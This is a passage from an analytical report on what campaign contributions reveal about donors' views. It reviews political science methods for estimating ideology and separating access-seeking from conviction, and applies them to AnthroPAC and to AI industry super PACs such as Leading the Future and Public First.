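Both methods find the scale that best explains who gives to whom. Bonica (2016), in *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions*, points out that calling this scale "ideology" is the researcher's interpretation. The scale may differ from the one that best explains how Congress votes. Abortion, for example, attracts many donors but rarely comes up for more than a handful of votes in a Congress, so it probably counts for more in a scale built from gifts than in one built from votes.

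To fix this, Bonica trained a model to predict candidates' DW-NOMINATE scores, a standard measure that places members of Congress close together if they tend to vote the same way. He used data on 1,718 candidates who had these scores and about 64,000 donors who had each given to at least 15 of them. He also included the candidates' party, home state and gender, and a summary of the money from less active donors. He then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to find which donors' gifts go with which voting records. He tested this method by repeatedly leaving out a tenth of the candidates and predicting their scores with a model trained on the rest.

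The correlations with DW-NOMINATE were:

| Score | All members | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFscores | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| PAC model | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Model trained on votes | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Members' votes in their first term only | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The figures for all members make every method look better than it is, because Democrats and Republicans vote so differently that a score based only on party would also do well. The columns for each party are a better test, and there the trained model does far better than the other two donation-based scores. It did about as well (0.81 for Democrats and 0.84 for Republicans) when Bonica used only money that candidates had raised before entering Congress. The PAC model does better than CFscores among Democrats and worse among Republicans, so allowing for other motives did not clearly improve the match with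 votes, although the PAC model covers fewer members.

The trained model has two drawbacks for studying AI companies. It scores candidates, so to place a donor, the analyst must average the predicted scores of the donor's recipients. It also captures only disagreements that show up in votes. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the freeze on state AI laws, for example, provides almost no information about how senators differ on AI.

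### Do the scores predict votes better than party does?

Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, used a harder test, measuring how much better each score predicts members' votes than party alone. For House votes from 2001 to 2012, party alone predicted 91.7% correctly and CFscores 91.8%, which removes about 1% of the errors. DW-NOMINATE, which is calculated from the votes themselves, removed 15%. For new House members, scores based on fundraising before they took office removed 3.5% of the errors in predicting their later votes. For sitting senators, CFscores did slightly worse than party alone.

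Bonica's results for 1979 to 2014 look better. CFscores classified 88.3% of House votes correctly, against 87% for party and 90% for DW-NOMINATE, so their improvement over party was more than two-fifths as large as DW-NOMINATE's. The longer period probably explains much of the difference. Over those years, the share of House votes that could be predicted from party alone rose from 80% to 92%, which left less room for any other score to improve on party. CFscores are therefore likely to add less in today's Congress than they did in the 1980s.

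Estimates based on donors can put individual members in the wrong part of their party. Tausanovitch and Warshaw note that Dave Reichert's votes in 2010 put him among the most liberal House Republicans, but his donors put him in the party's conservative wing. Henry Waxman's votes put him among the most liberal Democrats, though in several Congresses his donors put him in the more conservative half of his party.

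CFscores perform worse for Democrats in the newest evidence. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang 2026) compares scores for House candidates from 2016 to 2024. Among Democrats, CFscores had almost no correlation with voting scores (0.017) and a slightly negative correlation with a measure of the positions on their campaign websites. CFscores were still somewhat informative among Republicans, since those with more conservative scores voted against their party less often. The researchers found no such link between CFscores and party loyalty among Democrats.

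Voting scores can be wrong too. DW-NOMINATE places some of the most progressive House Democrats among the party's moderates, because they sometimes join Republicans in voting against bills they consider too weak. Bonica and Woodruff give the example of Roy Moore, who lost his post as chief justice of Alabama after defying federal orders to remove a monument to the Ten Commandments. Scores based on his donors and on his own gifts place him on the far right, but a score based on his votes places him on the far left of his court. A mismatch between gifts and votes therefore doesn't show which is misleading. For Democrats, though, the poor match with campaign websites suggests that faulty voting scores aren't the whole explanation.

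This weakness matters for the AI companies because so much of their employees' money goes to one party. In Transformer's data, nearly all the gifts from OpenAI staff went to two Democrats. A CFscore can confirm that these donors lean left, but it can't reliably show whether they are moderate or radical Democrats, let alone what they think about AI.

### Do the scores match what donors believe?

Predicting how a candidate will vote is a different task from measuring what a donor thinks. One way to test the second is to take politicians who also give money and compare the scores based on their fundraising with the scores based on their personal gifts. Bonica and Woodruff report that the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94 overall, 0.78 among Democrats and 0.68 among Republicans. But politicians follow politics for a living, and an engineer who gives once or twice may choose candidates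 much less carefully.

Surveys of ordinary donors allow a more direct test. Seth Hill and Gregory Huber matched survey respondents to their gifts in DIME and compared the donors' scores with their answers to nine policy questions. Bonica, citing a 2015 draft of their study, reports a correlation of 0.49 among Republicans but only 0.10 among Democrats. Hill and Huber concluded that gifts don't distinguish between donors in the same party.

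Bonica disputes this. Hill and Huber used only gifts from the 2011–12 election cycle, and most of their scores came from a single gift, often to a presidential candidate. Donors to Barack Obama would all have had much the same score, whatever they thought about policy. The dataset also included a little random noise to protect respondents' privacy. The survey measure was also a poor standard for comparison. When Bonica used it to predict donors' answers to ten other policy questions, it was right 78.1% of the time, hardly better than the 77.6% he got from party alone.

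These are good reasons to doubt the 0.10, but they don't show that the true figure is high. A weak measure could produce a low figure whether the true relationship is strong or absent. In a 2019 article, Bonica compared donors' scores with their views on particular policies and found support for the scores, both within and between parties.

His objection about single gifts applies fully to AI company staff. A donor who has given to only one candidate gets that candidate's score, apart from the stretching. If 30 engineers each give only to Bores, they will all have the same score, whether or not they agree with one another. For donors like these, a plain list of recipients is more informative than an ideal point.

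### Why a split donor looks like a moderate

In the worked example, Ben gave equally to a moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican and scored 0. Had he given equally to P and S, the candidates at the two extremes, he would also have scored 0. At least three kinds of donor can end up at that point:

- A moderate gives to Q and R because their centrist views are close to the donor's own.
- A company gives to P and S because they are the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on a committee that regulates it.
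- A donor who cares only about AI safety gives to P and S because both want independent audits of AI developers, and ignores everything else they stand for.

In Bonica's data, the political committee of the Veterans of Foreign Wars gave to 827 candidates, with 54% of the money going to Republicans. Its recipients' average score was 0.08, close to the midpoint between the average Democrat at −0.32 and the average Republican at 0.39. A veterans' group has obvious reasons to support friends of veterans in both parties and to stay on good terms with both, so this average doesn't show that the group holds centrist views on taxes or abortion.

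Reporting the spread of the recipients' scores along with the average helps a little. The standard deviation, which measures that spread, was 0.34 for the veterans' committee and 0.11 for the PAC of the Blue Dogs, a group of moderate Democrats. A narrow spread around the centre suggests a donor who likes centrists, while a wide one suggests a donor who gives across the spectrum. But the company and the safety donor in the list above would both have a wide spread, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as when they gave and what their recipients had in common.

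The problem is likely to affect donors on both sides of the AI dispute. A donor who copied the Public First network's bipartisan choices could score near the centre despite holding very firm views about AI, and so could a corporate PAC that gave to every powerful incumbent and had no view on AI.

### Liberal donors who oppose regulation

A left-right score helps predict someone's view of AI only if views on AI line up with views on other issues. Political scientists call this alignment "issue constraint." It is strong on the subjects the parties regularly fight over, so a politician who opposes a higher minimum wage will very probably oppose universal health care too.

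Positions on different issues are less closely aligned within each party. Bonica compared how the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, and NARAL, which campaigned for abortion rights, had rated members of Congress who served between 1979 and 2008. The scores from the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.70 overall, but only 0.43 among Democrats and 0.37 among Republicans. A Democrat's position on abortion was therefore a poor guide to how friendly they were to business compared with other Democrats.

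Technology entrepreneurs are an even clearer case. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 of them for a 2019 paper, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. As a group, the entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution and social issues and favoured open trade and immigration, but they were conservative on government regulation of business. This combination was rare among the other wealthy or politically active groups the researchers surveyed.

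An entrepreneur with these views might give only to Democrats, out of concern for abortion rights or health care, and would have a liberal CFscore. Anyone who assumed that liberals want more regulation would wrongly conclude that this donor supports AI laws. The survey predates the current fight over AI safety laws, and someone can oppose regulation in general but want it for one unusually dangerous technology, so we can't infer from it what the founders of OpenAI or Anthropic think. But it shows that in this industry a liberal giving record is weak evidence of support for regulation.

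Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn are both conservative Republicans, so gifts to either would move a donor's estimated ideology in much the same direction, even though the two senators took opposite sides on the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. To find out which side of that dispute a donor is funding, an analyst needs a separate score for candidates' positions on AI policy.

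## Telling a wish for access from conviction: what split giving signals

Scores of candidates' views on AI are evidence of a donor's own views only if the donor chose the candidates for those views, but company PACs often choose candidates because of the posts they hold in government.

Nobody can observe a donor's motive directly, but donors who want access should back different candidates from donors who want to elect allies. Political scientists have worked out several ways to tell the two groups apart.

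### What each motive predicts

For an access-seeking donor, money given to a loser is wasted, and so is money given to a winner with no say over the donor's business. In its simplest form:

Value of a gift to an access-seeker = candidate's chance of winning × candidate's power over the donor's business

The candidate's views don't appear in this formula at all. An ideological donor, by contrast, wants to change who wins:

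Value of a gift to an ideological donor = increase in the candidate's chance of winning × (donor's distance from the opponent − donor's distance from the candidate)

"Distance" means how far a candidate's views are from the donor's. A gift helps most in a close race and does almost nothing for a candidate who will win anyway. If the opponent's views are closer to the donor's, the part in brackets is negative and the donor gives nothing.

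Here is how two invented candidates would look to each kind of donor:

| | Committee chair in a safe seat who disagrees with the donor | Challenger in a toss-up race who agrees with the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 95% | 50% |
| Power over the donor's business, out of 10 | 9 | 2 |
| **Value to an access-seeker** | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Gain in chance of winning from the gift | 0.01 points | 0.2 points |
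| Advantage over the opponent in closeness to the donor | −4 | +6 |
| **Value to an ideological donor** | −0.04 | 1.2 |

The two kinds of value are measured in different units, so only each donor's ranking of the candidates matters. The access-seeker prefers the chair, and the ideological donor prefers the challenger.

Snyder (1990), in *Campaign Contributions as Investments*, built a version of the access model in which donors buy favours before they know whether the candidate can deliver them. Ignoring interest, a candidate who has promised favours worth $200,000 and has a 60% chance of winning should attract $120,000 in contributions. The model fitted open-seat House races from 1980 to 1986 well. Snyder (1993), in *The Market for Campaign Contributions*, tested it on Senate races and found that it fitted giving by "investor" PACs but not by ideological PACs, parties or individuals. This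 suggests that these other donors give for different reasons from investor PACs.

The two models disagree about at least six things that an analyst can look up:

| What to check | Access-seeking donor | Ideological donor |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to incumbents | High, in both parties | High only if the incumbents share the donor's views |
| A member joins or leaves a committee that matters to the donor | Gifts rise or fall | Little change |
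| Candidates certain to win | Gives to them | Saves the money for close races |
| Both candidates in one race | May give to both | Gives to one, since the gifts would cancel out |
| The winner is someone the donor opposed | May give after the election | Gives nothing |
| A chamber changes hands | Moves money to the new majority | Keeps backing the same side, or gives it more |

Each test has exceptions. Many like-minded politicians are incumbents, so an ideological donor may give to plenty of them. Safe incumbents also pass money to colleagues in close races, so a gift to a party leader could come from a committed partisan. An analyst should run as many tests as the data allow.

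### What happens when a politician gains power

Incumbents raise more money than challengers partly because they tend to represent places where their party is already popular. In *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, Myers, Silfa and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by comparing districts a party had barely won with districts it had barely lost. These districts should be similar, so any difference in the party's share of donations at the next election probably comes from holding the seat.

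| Effect of narrowly winning a seat in Congress on the party's share of donations next time | Elections up to 2010 | Elections after 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate PACs | +49 points | +65 points |
| Individual donors | +14 points | +3 points |

Corporate PACs as a group change sides when a few hundred votes go the other way, which a donor who cares about a party's ideas has no reason to do. It is less clear that they do this more than they used to, because a different estimation method, applied to state and federal offices together, put the effect at 46 points in both periods. Individuals who had made at least ten gifts still favoured incumbents by 23 points after 2010, so we shouldn't assume that a technology executive who gives often does so out of conviction.

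Committee posts allow a sharper test because they give a member power over some industries and not others. Romer and Snyder (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Dynamics of PAC Contributions*, followed House members as they changed committees and found strong ties between certain types of PAC and certain committees. They also found that PACs were not equally ready to add members who joined a committee and to drop members who left. PACs may keep giving to members who move because they value long relationships, according to the project's grant summary (National Science Foundation, 1993). A donor that keeps giving to a politician who has lost power may therefore be protecting an old investment rather than supporting an ally.

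Members often choose their committees, so a representative who likes banks may ask for the banking committee, and banks might have supported that person anyway. Powell and Grimmer avoided this problem in *Money in Exile* (2016) by studying members who were forced off their committees. When a party loses many House seats, it also loses committee seats, and some of its members have to leave. As the models predict, industries overseen by the committee cut their gifts to these "exiled" members and gave instead to the new members from the opposite party, while partisan groups gave the exiled members more, apparently to help them keep their House seats.

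Fouirnaies and Hall (2017), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, extended the test to state legislatures, using committee rosters from 1988 to 2014. They compared the change in an industry's gifts to legislators who joined a relevant committee with the change for legislators who did not. In a 2016 draft, they estimated that joining raised the industry's gifts by roughly 25%. Donors from unrelated industries mostly gave no more than before. The effect was largest for insurance and close to zero for defence and education, where interest groups may have more to gain in Washington.

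The draft also shows that a raw comparison can be misleading. On its logarithmic scale, the raw gap between committee members and other legislators was 1.34, but the effect of joining was only 0.25. Most of the gap therefore reflected which legislators got onto the committee. If an AI company gave heavily to members of a technology committee, an analyst can't attribute all of that giving to the committee seat.

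Interest groups also gave more to legislators who gained procedural power, either by joining the rules committee, which decides how bills reach the floor, or by taking charge of committee assignments. Where states introduced term limits, groups stopped favouring the legislators who made those assignments but continued to favour committee members. That makes sense if groups must cultivate legislators for years before they benefit from influence over appointments.

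### Executives also give for access

Bonica found that executives' gifts usually look more ideological than those of their companies' PACs, but committee assignments affect executives' gifts too. Teso (2022), in *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, matched 401,557 directors and executives of 14,807 companies to their gifts from 1999 to 2018. When a member of Congress joined a committee relevant to a company, that company's directors and executives became 11% more likely to give to that member.

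The increase was 20% for members of the majority party, larger still for committee chairs, and almost exactly zero for members of the minority. This suggests that executives weren't giving simply because joining a committee showed that a member cared about the same subjects as they did. If they were, members of the minority party should have benefited too.

Teso estimates that the wish for access explains 13% of the gap between executives' giving to members on relevant committees and to other members. The true share could be higher, since he counts only committee posts as a source of power. Even at 13%, the access-seeking part came to about $20 million, over half of what the same companies' PACs gave to members of Congress. A founder's personal gift to a senior member of a technology committee could therefore be a form of lobbying, and shouldn't be treated as a sign of the founder's beliefs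 without more evidence.

### Comparing gifts with positions on bills

These studies all show that donors respond to power, but not whether a donor who gives to both parties is a real moderate. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, note that scholars use gifts to infer both a group's strategy and its ideology. To separate the two, researchers need evidence of the group's views other than its gifts.

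Thieme (2020), in *Moderation or Strategy?*, found such evidence in Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which require or allow lobbyists to declare whether their clients support or oppose each bill they lobby on. A company might give to legislators on both sides while its lobbyists tell the state its position on each bill. According to the Public Affairs Council's *‘Sophisticated Strategies’ Drive PAC Giving* (2019), the data cover almost 700 business groups from 2003 to 2016 and include 47,000 positions on 13,000 versions of bills.

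Thieme treated each declared position as if it were a vote. Because legislators voted on the same bills, he could place groups and legislators on one scale. Thieme (2017), in *Ideology and Extremism of Interest Groups*, an earlier and longer paper, describes the method as an item-response model, a technique that also underlies many school tests. In outline:

Chance of supporting a bill = a number that rises with [how sharply the bill divides left from right × (the group's ideal point − the bill's dividing point)]

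The dividing point is where a legislator or group is equally likely to support or oppose the bill. The sign reverses for a bill that the left supports. The model estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the recorded votes and positions.

Suppose a trade group gives equally to a Democrat at −0.5 and a Republican at +0.5. A score based on its gifts would be 0. If the group sided with most Republicans on 36 of the 40 bills it lobbied on, the item-response model would place it well to the right of 0. The difference between the two scores shows how much its gifts hide its views.

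Thieme found that most corporations and trade groups had more conservative policy preferences than their gifts implied (80% of them, according to the Public Affairs Council). They tended to give to moderate legislators and incumbents and to spread their money across both parties. Thieme concludes that many business interests use gifts to influence officials they disagree with, and that a moderate giving record need not mean moderate views.

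Gifts are still some evidence of a group's positions, despite his results. The earlier paper found that scores based on positions correlated strongly with scores based on contributions, but the position scores were more extreme, mainly because of conservative-leaning groups. Gifts can therefore be a fair guide to which of two business groups is further right, while making both look closer to the centre than they are.

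One reason for caution is that groups choose which bills to lobby on. A manufacturers' association will take positions on business taxes and workplace rules, where it is likely to be conservative, and stay silent on abortion. Its score may then reflect its position on business regulation rather than its overall ideology. This matters less to someone who is studying only regulation. Lobbyists may also declare positions tactically, for example by supporting a weak bill to head off a stronger one.

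At the federal level, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, scored more than 2,600 interest groups by their positions on bills in Congress and found little conservative skew among groups as a whole. They did find one when they gave more weight to groups that spent more on PAC contributions and lobbying. Their sample included many kinds of groups besides businesses, so these findings are compatible with Thieme's.

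An AI company with a bipartisan PAC does not necessarily oppose regulation in secret. Thieme's groups came from ordinary industries in three Midwestern states. An AI developer might secretly have a strong wish for regulation, or it might have no hidden preference. Its positions on particular bills can help show which is true.

### Do the gifts buy anything?

Access is a more plausible motive for giving if donations bring it. The best direct evidence that they do comes from a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman, published in 2016. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting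 donors.

Since the attendees were donors in both cases, the difference came from what the offices were told. But the experiment involved an advocacy group and its members, so it doesn't show what a technology company's $3,500 buys. It also measured meetings, which may not change anyone's vote.

There are good reasons to doubt that political gifts often change legislators' votes. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of the question. In about three out of four cases, gifts had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the unexpected direction. They concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption, meaning that people give because they enjoy taking part. They found it puzzling that organised interests give at all.

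In *Quid Pro Quo?*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) looked for a financial return on political giving. They compared companies whose favoured candidate had narrowly won with companies whose candidate had narrowly lost, and found no evidence that a candidate's win made a company more valuable. This is strong evidence against large favours on average, but it doesn't rule out small ones, or access that a company can get from either candidate after the election.

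The amounts are also small for a company hoping to buy policy. Lobbying budgets have historically exceeded PAC gifts by more than ten to one, according to Bonica, and Teso reports that 95% of public companies have never contributed to a candidate. PACs may mainly help lobbyists. Kim, Stuckatz and Wolters compared companies that had given to a politician with similar companies that had not. According to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, they found that a politician was 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to be involved later in bills a company lobbied on if the company had already given to that politician. Companies seem to give to politicians they expect to need to talk to.

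These doubts matter more for judging a donor's influence than its motive, because a company can give in the hope of gaining access even if that access turns out to be worthless.

### Four reasons to give to both sides

A donor may split its giving to gain access, but three other explanations are common. It may back both sides because it doesn't know who will win. It may care about one issue that has supporters in both parties. Or what looks like one donor may be several people at the same company who disagree.

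| Explanation | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Recipients have power over the donor's business and hold a mixture of views; gifts follow the posts | Gifts to powerless challengers who agree with the donor |
| Hedging | Gifts to both candidates in an uncertain race, or to the winner after backing the loser | Gifts to one side only in close races |
| One issue in both parties | Recipients disagree about most things but agree on that issue | Gifts to powerful opponents on that issue |
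| Disagreement inside the company | Different people each give consistently to one side | The same person or PAC gives to both sides |

Donors who seek access and donors who hedge can be hard to tell apart because both want good relations with the winner, but they respond differently to uncertainty about who will win. A hedging donor has a reason to support both candidates in a close race but can drop the weaker one when the result becomes clear. A donor seeking access to committee members can give to safe Democrats and safe Republicans in different districts without supporting opponents in the same race.

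When a donor gives to both parties, the most useful evidence of whether it is backing a single issue is which powerful people it gave nothing. A donor that wants independent audits of AI developers might give to a Democrat and a Republican who both support them. If both recipients sit on the technology committee, the gifts also fit a wish for access. Access becomes the better explanation if the donor also gives to the committee's chair, who opposes audits, but conviction is the better explanation if it skips the chair and funds a little-known challenger who supports them.

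Internal disagreement is easiest to detect because the donors are named individually. For example, OpenAI's staff and president gave to opposing sides in the same race, but none of them gave to both.

Moderate views are another possible reason for an individual to give to both parties. The sociologist Jennifer Heerwig found that more frequent donors were more likely to split their gifts, and that those who did favoured moderate incumbents in each party. Bipartisan giving by individuals has declined since the late 1980s, so it is more unusual, and more worth explaining, when an AI founder does it than when a corporate PAC does.

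### AnthroPAC

Anthropic's PAC is a good case for these tests because its donors also give under their own names. AnthroPAC registered with the FEC on 3 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It has a bipartisan board, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* predicted that it would support candidates who align with the company's interests in shaping federal AI policy.

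Anthropic had reasons to want political support in Washington at the time. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in late February after they disagreed about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic had sued in March.

Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) lists $198,250 in gifts to 81 candidates as of 1 December. Matching those names to the membership of the 2025–26 Congress gives these results:

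| Recipients | Number | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 43 | $104,000 | 52.5% |
| Democrats | 38 | $94,250 | 47.5% |
| Members of the 2025–26 Congress | 80 or 81 | $195,750 or $198,250 | 98.7% or 100% |
| Senators not up for election in 2026 | 18 | $55,000 | 27.7% |
| Members of House Energy and Commerce or Senate Commerce | 20 | $55,750 | 28.1% |

The uncertainty about incumbents comes from the name Mike Rogers, which could refer to the Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee or the former Michigan congressman who ran for the Senate in 2026. Either way, almost all the money went to people already in Congress.

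The party split is close to the Republicans' 51% share of seats after the 2024 elections. A PAC that gave to members without regard to party would end up with about the same split. AnthroPAC also gave $15,000 to each of the four Democratic and Republican committees for House and Senate elections. It gave to the two Senate committees on the same day, 6 August, and because those gifts were equal, they cancel out as attempts to change who controls the Senate.

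More than a quarter of the candidate money went to senators who weren't on the 2026 ballot. Chuck Schumer, Mark Kelly and Bernie Moreno, for example, each received $3,500 at least two years before their next election. A gift that early might help a senator prepare for a future race, but a donor mainly interested in the 2026 results would have done better to give to candidates running that year.

The House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce committees have broad responsibility for technology law. Their members make up about 15% of Congress but received 28% of the money. Given Fouirnaies and Hall's results, some of that gap may reflect the kind of politician who joins these committees.

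National security committees may have mattered as much. Each chamber has committees for armed services, foreign affairs and intelligence, and each committee has a chair and a senior member from the minority party. If the Mike Rogers on the list is the Alabama one, AnthroPAC gave to 10 of those 12 people, a total of $28,500. Its largest recipient was James Risch, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, with $7,500. This pattern fits a company in dispute with the Pentagon, but an analyst who decides which committees are relevant after seeing the recipients can make almost any PAC look strategic. It is better to choose the committees beforehand and use the same ones for every company.

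Employees' own gifts went mostly to people they wanted to get into Congress, while their PAC gave to people already there. Of the seven candidates on Transformer's list of recipients, only Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was in Congress, and she got about 2% of the money. None of the seven appears on AnthroPAC's list.

This contrast also appears outside Anthropic. *Who Gives to American Trade and Professional Association Political Action Committees* surveyed donors to association PACs in the 2021–22 election cycle and found that they gave to one side of politics as individuals, while the PACs they funded gave to both. The donors said they gave to the PACs mainly for material benefits. Some Anthropic staff may likewise see AnthroPAC as part of the cost of doing business in Washington.

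AnthroPAC could still have been pursuing one issue in both parties. The best evidence for this is that it gave nothing to Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and championed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. A PAC seeking access would normally want to be on good terms with him. However, AnthroPAC gave $3,500 to Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the current House proposal to override state AI laws. The PAC had also existed for only a few months, and Cruz might have declined a donation or been due to receive one later, so his omission is weak evidence compared with the rest of the list.

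A wish for access therefore best explains AnthroPAC's giving. The even party split does not prove that Anthropic's staff are politically balanced, nor does the gift to Obernolte prove that the company wants preemption.

### The Google, Microsoft and Amazon PACs

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have run similar employee-funded PACs for much longer, and all three give to both parties. In January 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees why theirs mattered, and he described access-seeking more plainly than executives usually do. He said the cheques were not large, but politicians hold dinners and weekend retreats, and a cheque gets the company's lobbyists invited.

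In January 2021, the Google, Microsoft and Amazon PACs faced a conflict between access and principle. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, 147 Republicans in Congress voted against accepting some of the 2020 election results, and all three PACs stopped giving to them. Google and Microsoft said they would withhold donations through the 2022 elections, while Amazon resumed some gifts before those elections.

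Refusing money to sitting members hurts a company's chances of access, so the suspensions show that something besides access mattered. It may have been the companies' principles, or pressure from employees who could stop funding the PAC. Meli and Gawehns (2025) found a similar mix of motives across big business in *Principled Pragmatism*. According to PoliSciData, companies cut their gifts to the objectors but kept giving relatively more to party leaders and members of influential committees.

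AnthroPAC's record is too short for that kind of test. The gifts and transfers on Transformer's page total $321,750, almost exactly what the PAC had spent by 14 October, so they probably include nothing from after the November election. Later filings will show whether it then gave to winners it had not supported before the election.

The change of control in the House will be a better test of all four PACs' motives. Republicans held 30 of the 54 seats on Energy and Commerce in 2025–26 and will lose some of them when Democrats take over in January 2027. AnthroPAC gave to eight of those Republicans. If the four PACs drop the Republicans who lose their committee seats and give to the Democrats who replace them, they will be acting like the business donors Powell and Grimmer studied. If a PAC instead keeps giving to the former committee members who share its position on AI, and passes over new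 members who don't, that will be much better evidence of conviction than anything in its 2026 record.

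## Reading what AI super PACs spend on

AnthroPAC gave each candidate it supported about $2,400 on average. A super PAC can spend millions on a single race, either to elect a candidate or to defeat one. Its choices can therefore reveal more about what its donors want from AI policy, if we know how the candidates differ on AI.

### One arm for each party

The candidates' parties reveal little about policy preferences, because Leading the Future and Public First each run one super PAC that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. Leading the Future copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

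| | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Arm for Democrats | Protect Progress | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | Defend American Jobs | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Cedar Innovation Foundation | Build American AI | Public First Action |

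Leading the Future later added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres and began running ads in mid-October.

Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*. According to Sledge, the network built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the regulations the industry wanted, and spent freely on allies and potential allies in both parties. A major bill on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to an asset such as the dollar, later became law. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes the AI groups as following the same strategy.

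Spending by party, from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First*, looks like this:

| | Leading the Future, early December | Public First, 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | 0 |
| Against Republicans | 0 | $0.8 million |

Spending on the race of one Democrat, Alex Bores, helps explain why Leading the Future seems to lean Republican and Public First seems to lean Democratic. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting Bores and $2.4 million supporting other Democrats, well below what it spent on Republicans. All of Leading the Future's $8.2 million in spending against Democrats was in that race.

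Backing both parties can alienate partisans. A Republican who mainly wants his party to control Congress has reason to distrust a network that spent over $10 million helping Democrats, even if it spent more on his own side. Groups that stick to one party avoid this problem, but it is harder to tell why they chose their candidates. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists four Senate races in which Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent money. The group backed the Republican in all four. It might have chosen those candidates for their views on AI or simply because they were Republicans.

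### Scoring candidates on AI

To get past party, an analyst can give each candidate an issue score from −1 to +1 on a few questions chosen in advance. Two questions suit the current dispute:

- **State laws:** +1 for letting states keep their own AI laws, −1 for overriding them.
- **Duties on developers:** +1 for requiring large AI developers to do things such as report incidents and undergo audits, −1 for opposing such requirements.

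The two scores are best kept separate because someone can want strict federal rules and no state ones. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be a natural part of a comprehensive federal approach, although his group has fought attempts to override state laws.

The evidence comes from bills, votes and public statements. Writing a bill takes more effort than adding a line to a campaign website, so it should count for more:

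Issue score = sum of (each position × its weight) ÷ sum of the weights

Suppose a candidate sponsored a bill requiring audits (+1, with a weight of 3) but promises on their website to cut AI regulation (−1, with a weight of 1). The candidate's score for duties on developers is (3 − 1) ÷ 4, or +0.5. The weights are a matter of judgment, and trying others can show whether the result changes.

Evidence of a candidate's views should date from before the network spent any money on the candidate, since candidates may change their positions to attract or reward support. Scorers shouldn't know which network backed whom. They also can't use a network's support as evidence of a candidate's views, because the aim is to learn about the network from the candidates.

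Many candidates have said very little about AI. The Texas Tribune described the positions of several candidates in the March 2026 congressional primaries in Texas, and a strict scorer might code five of them this way:

| Candidate | Backed by | Stated position | State laws | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Allred (D) | Public First | A federal framework that doesn't override state rules | +1 | Unclear |
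| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | Stronger data protection and security at AI labs | Unclear | +1 |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Public First | Uniform national rules with safeguards; supports Trump's AI framework | −1 | Unclear |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Leading the Future | Cut regulations to stay ahead of China in AI | Unclear | −1 |
| Chris Gober (R) | Leading the Future | Technology investment to "defeat China" | Unclear | Unclear |

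Six of the ten scores are missing. Treating them as zeros would count candidates without a score as moderates, so the analyst should leave those candidates out and report how much of the network's money went to candidates with a score.

Mealer's case shows why a network's description of its own priorities can't replace checking the positions of the candidates it backs. Public First lists preserving state authority over AI among its priorities, but Mealer, whom it backed, said she wanted to help write Trump's framework into law, which recommends that Congress override burdensome state AI laws. Public First may have cared more about her support for safeguards than about state authority, or it may have known of views she hadn't stated publicly.

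### From candidates to spending

Once candidates have scores, the analyst can score the spending. Money for a candidate counts with the candidate's score, and money against a candidate counts with the sign reversed:

Spending score = sum of (amount × direction × candidate's score) ÷ total amount

The direction is +1 for support and −1 for opposition, as the super PAC reported it to the FEC.

This score can still mislead. If nearly every Democrat in Congress supports AI safety rules, a super PAC that backs safe Democrats to win their goodwill will look like a supporter of those rules. So each candidate needs to be compared with others the network could have backed. In a primary, the natural comparison is the average of the serious candidates in that race. For a safe incumbent, who may have no serious opponent, it is the average of safe incumbents from the same party. The adjusted formula is:

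Relative score = sum of (amount × direction × (candidate's score − comparison average)) ÷ total amount

Here is an invented network that spends $6 million on three races:

| | Adams, a safe incumbent | Baker, in an open primary | Cole, in an open primary |
|---|---|---|---|
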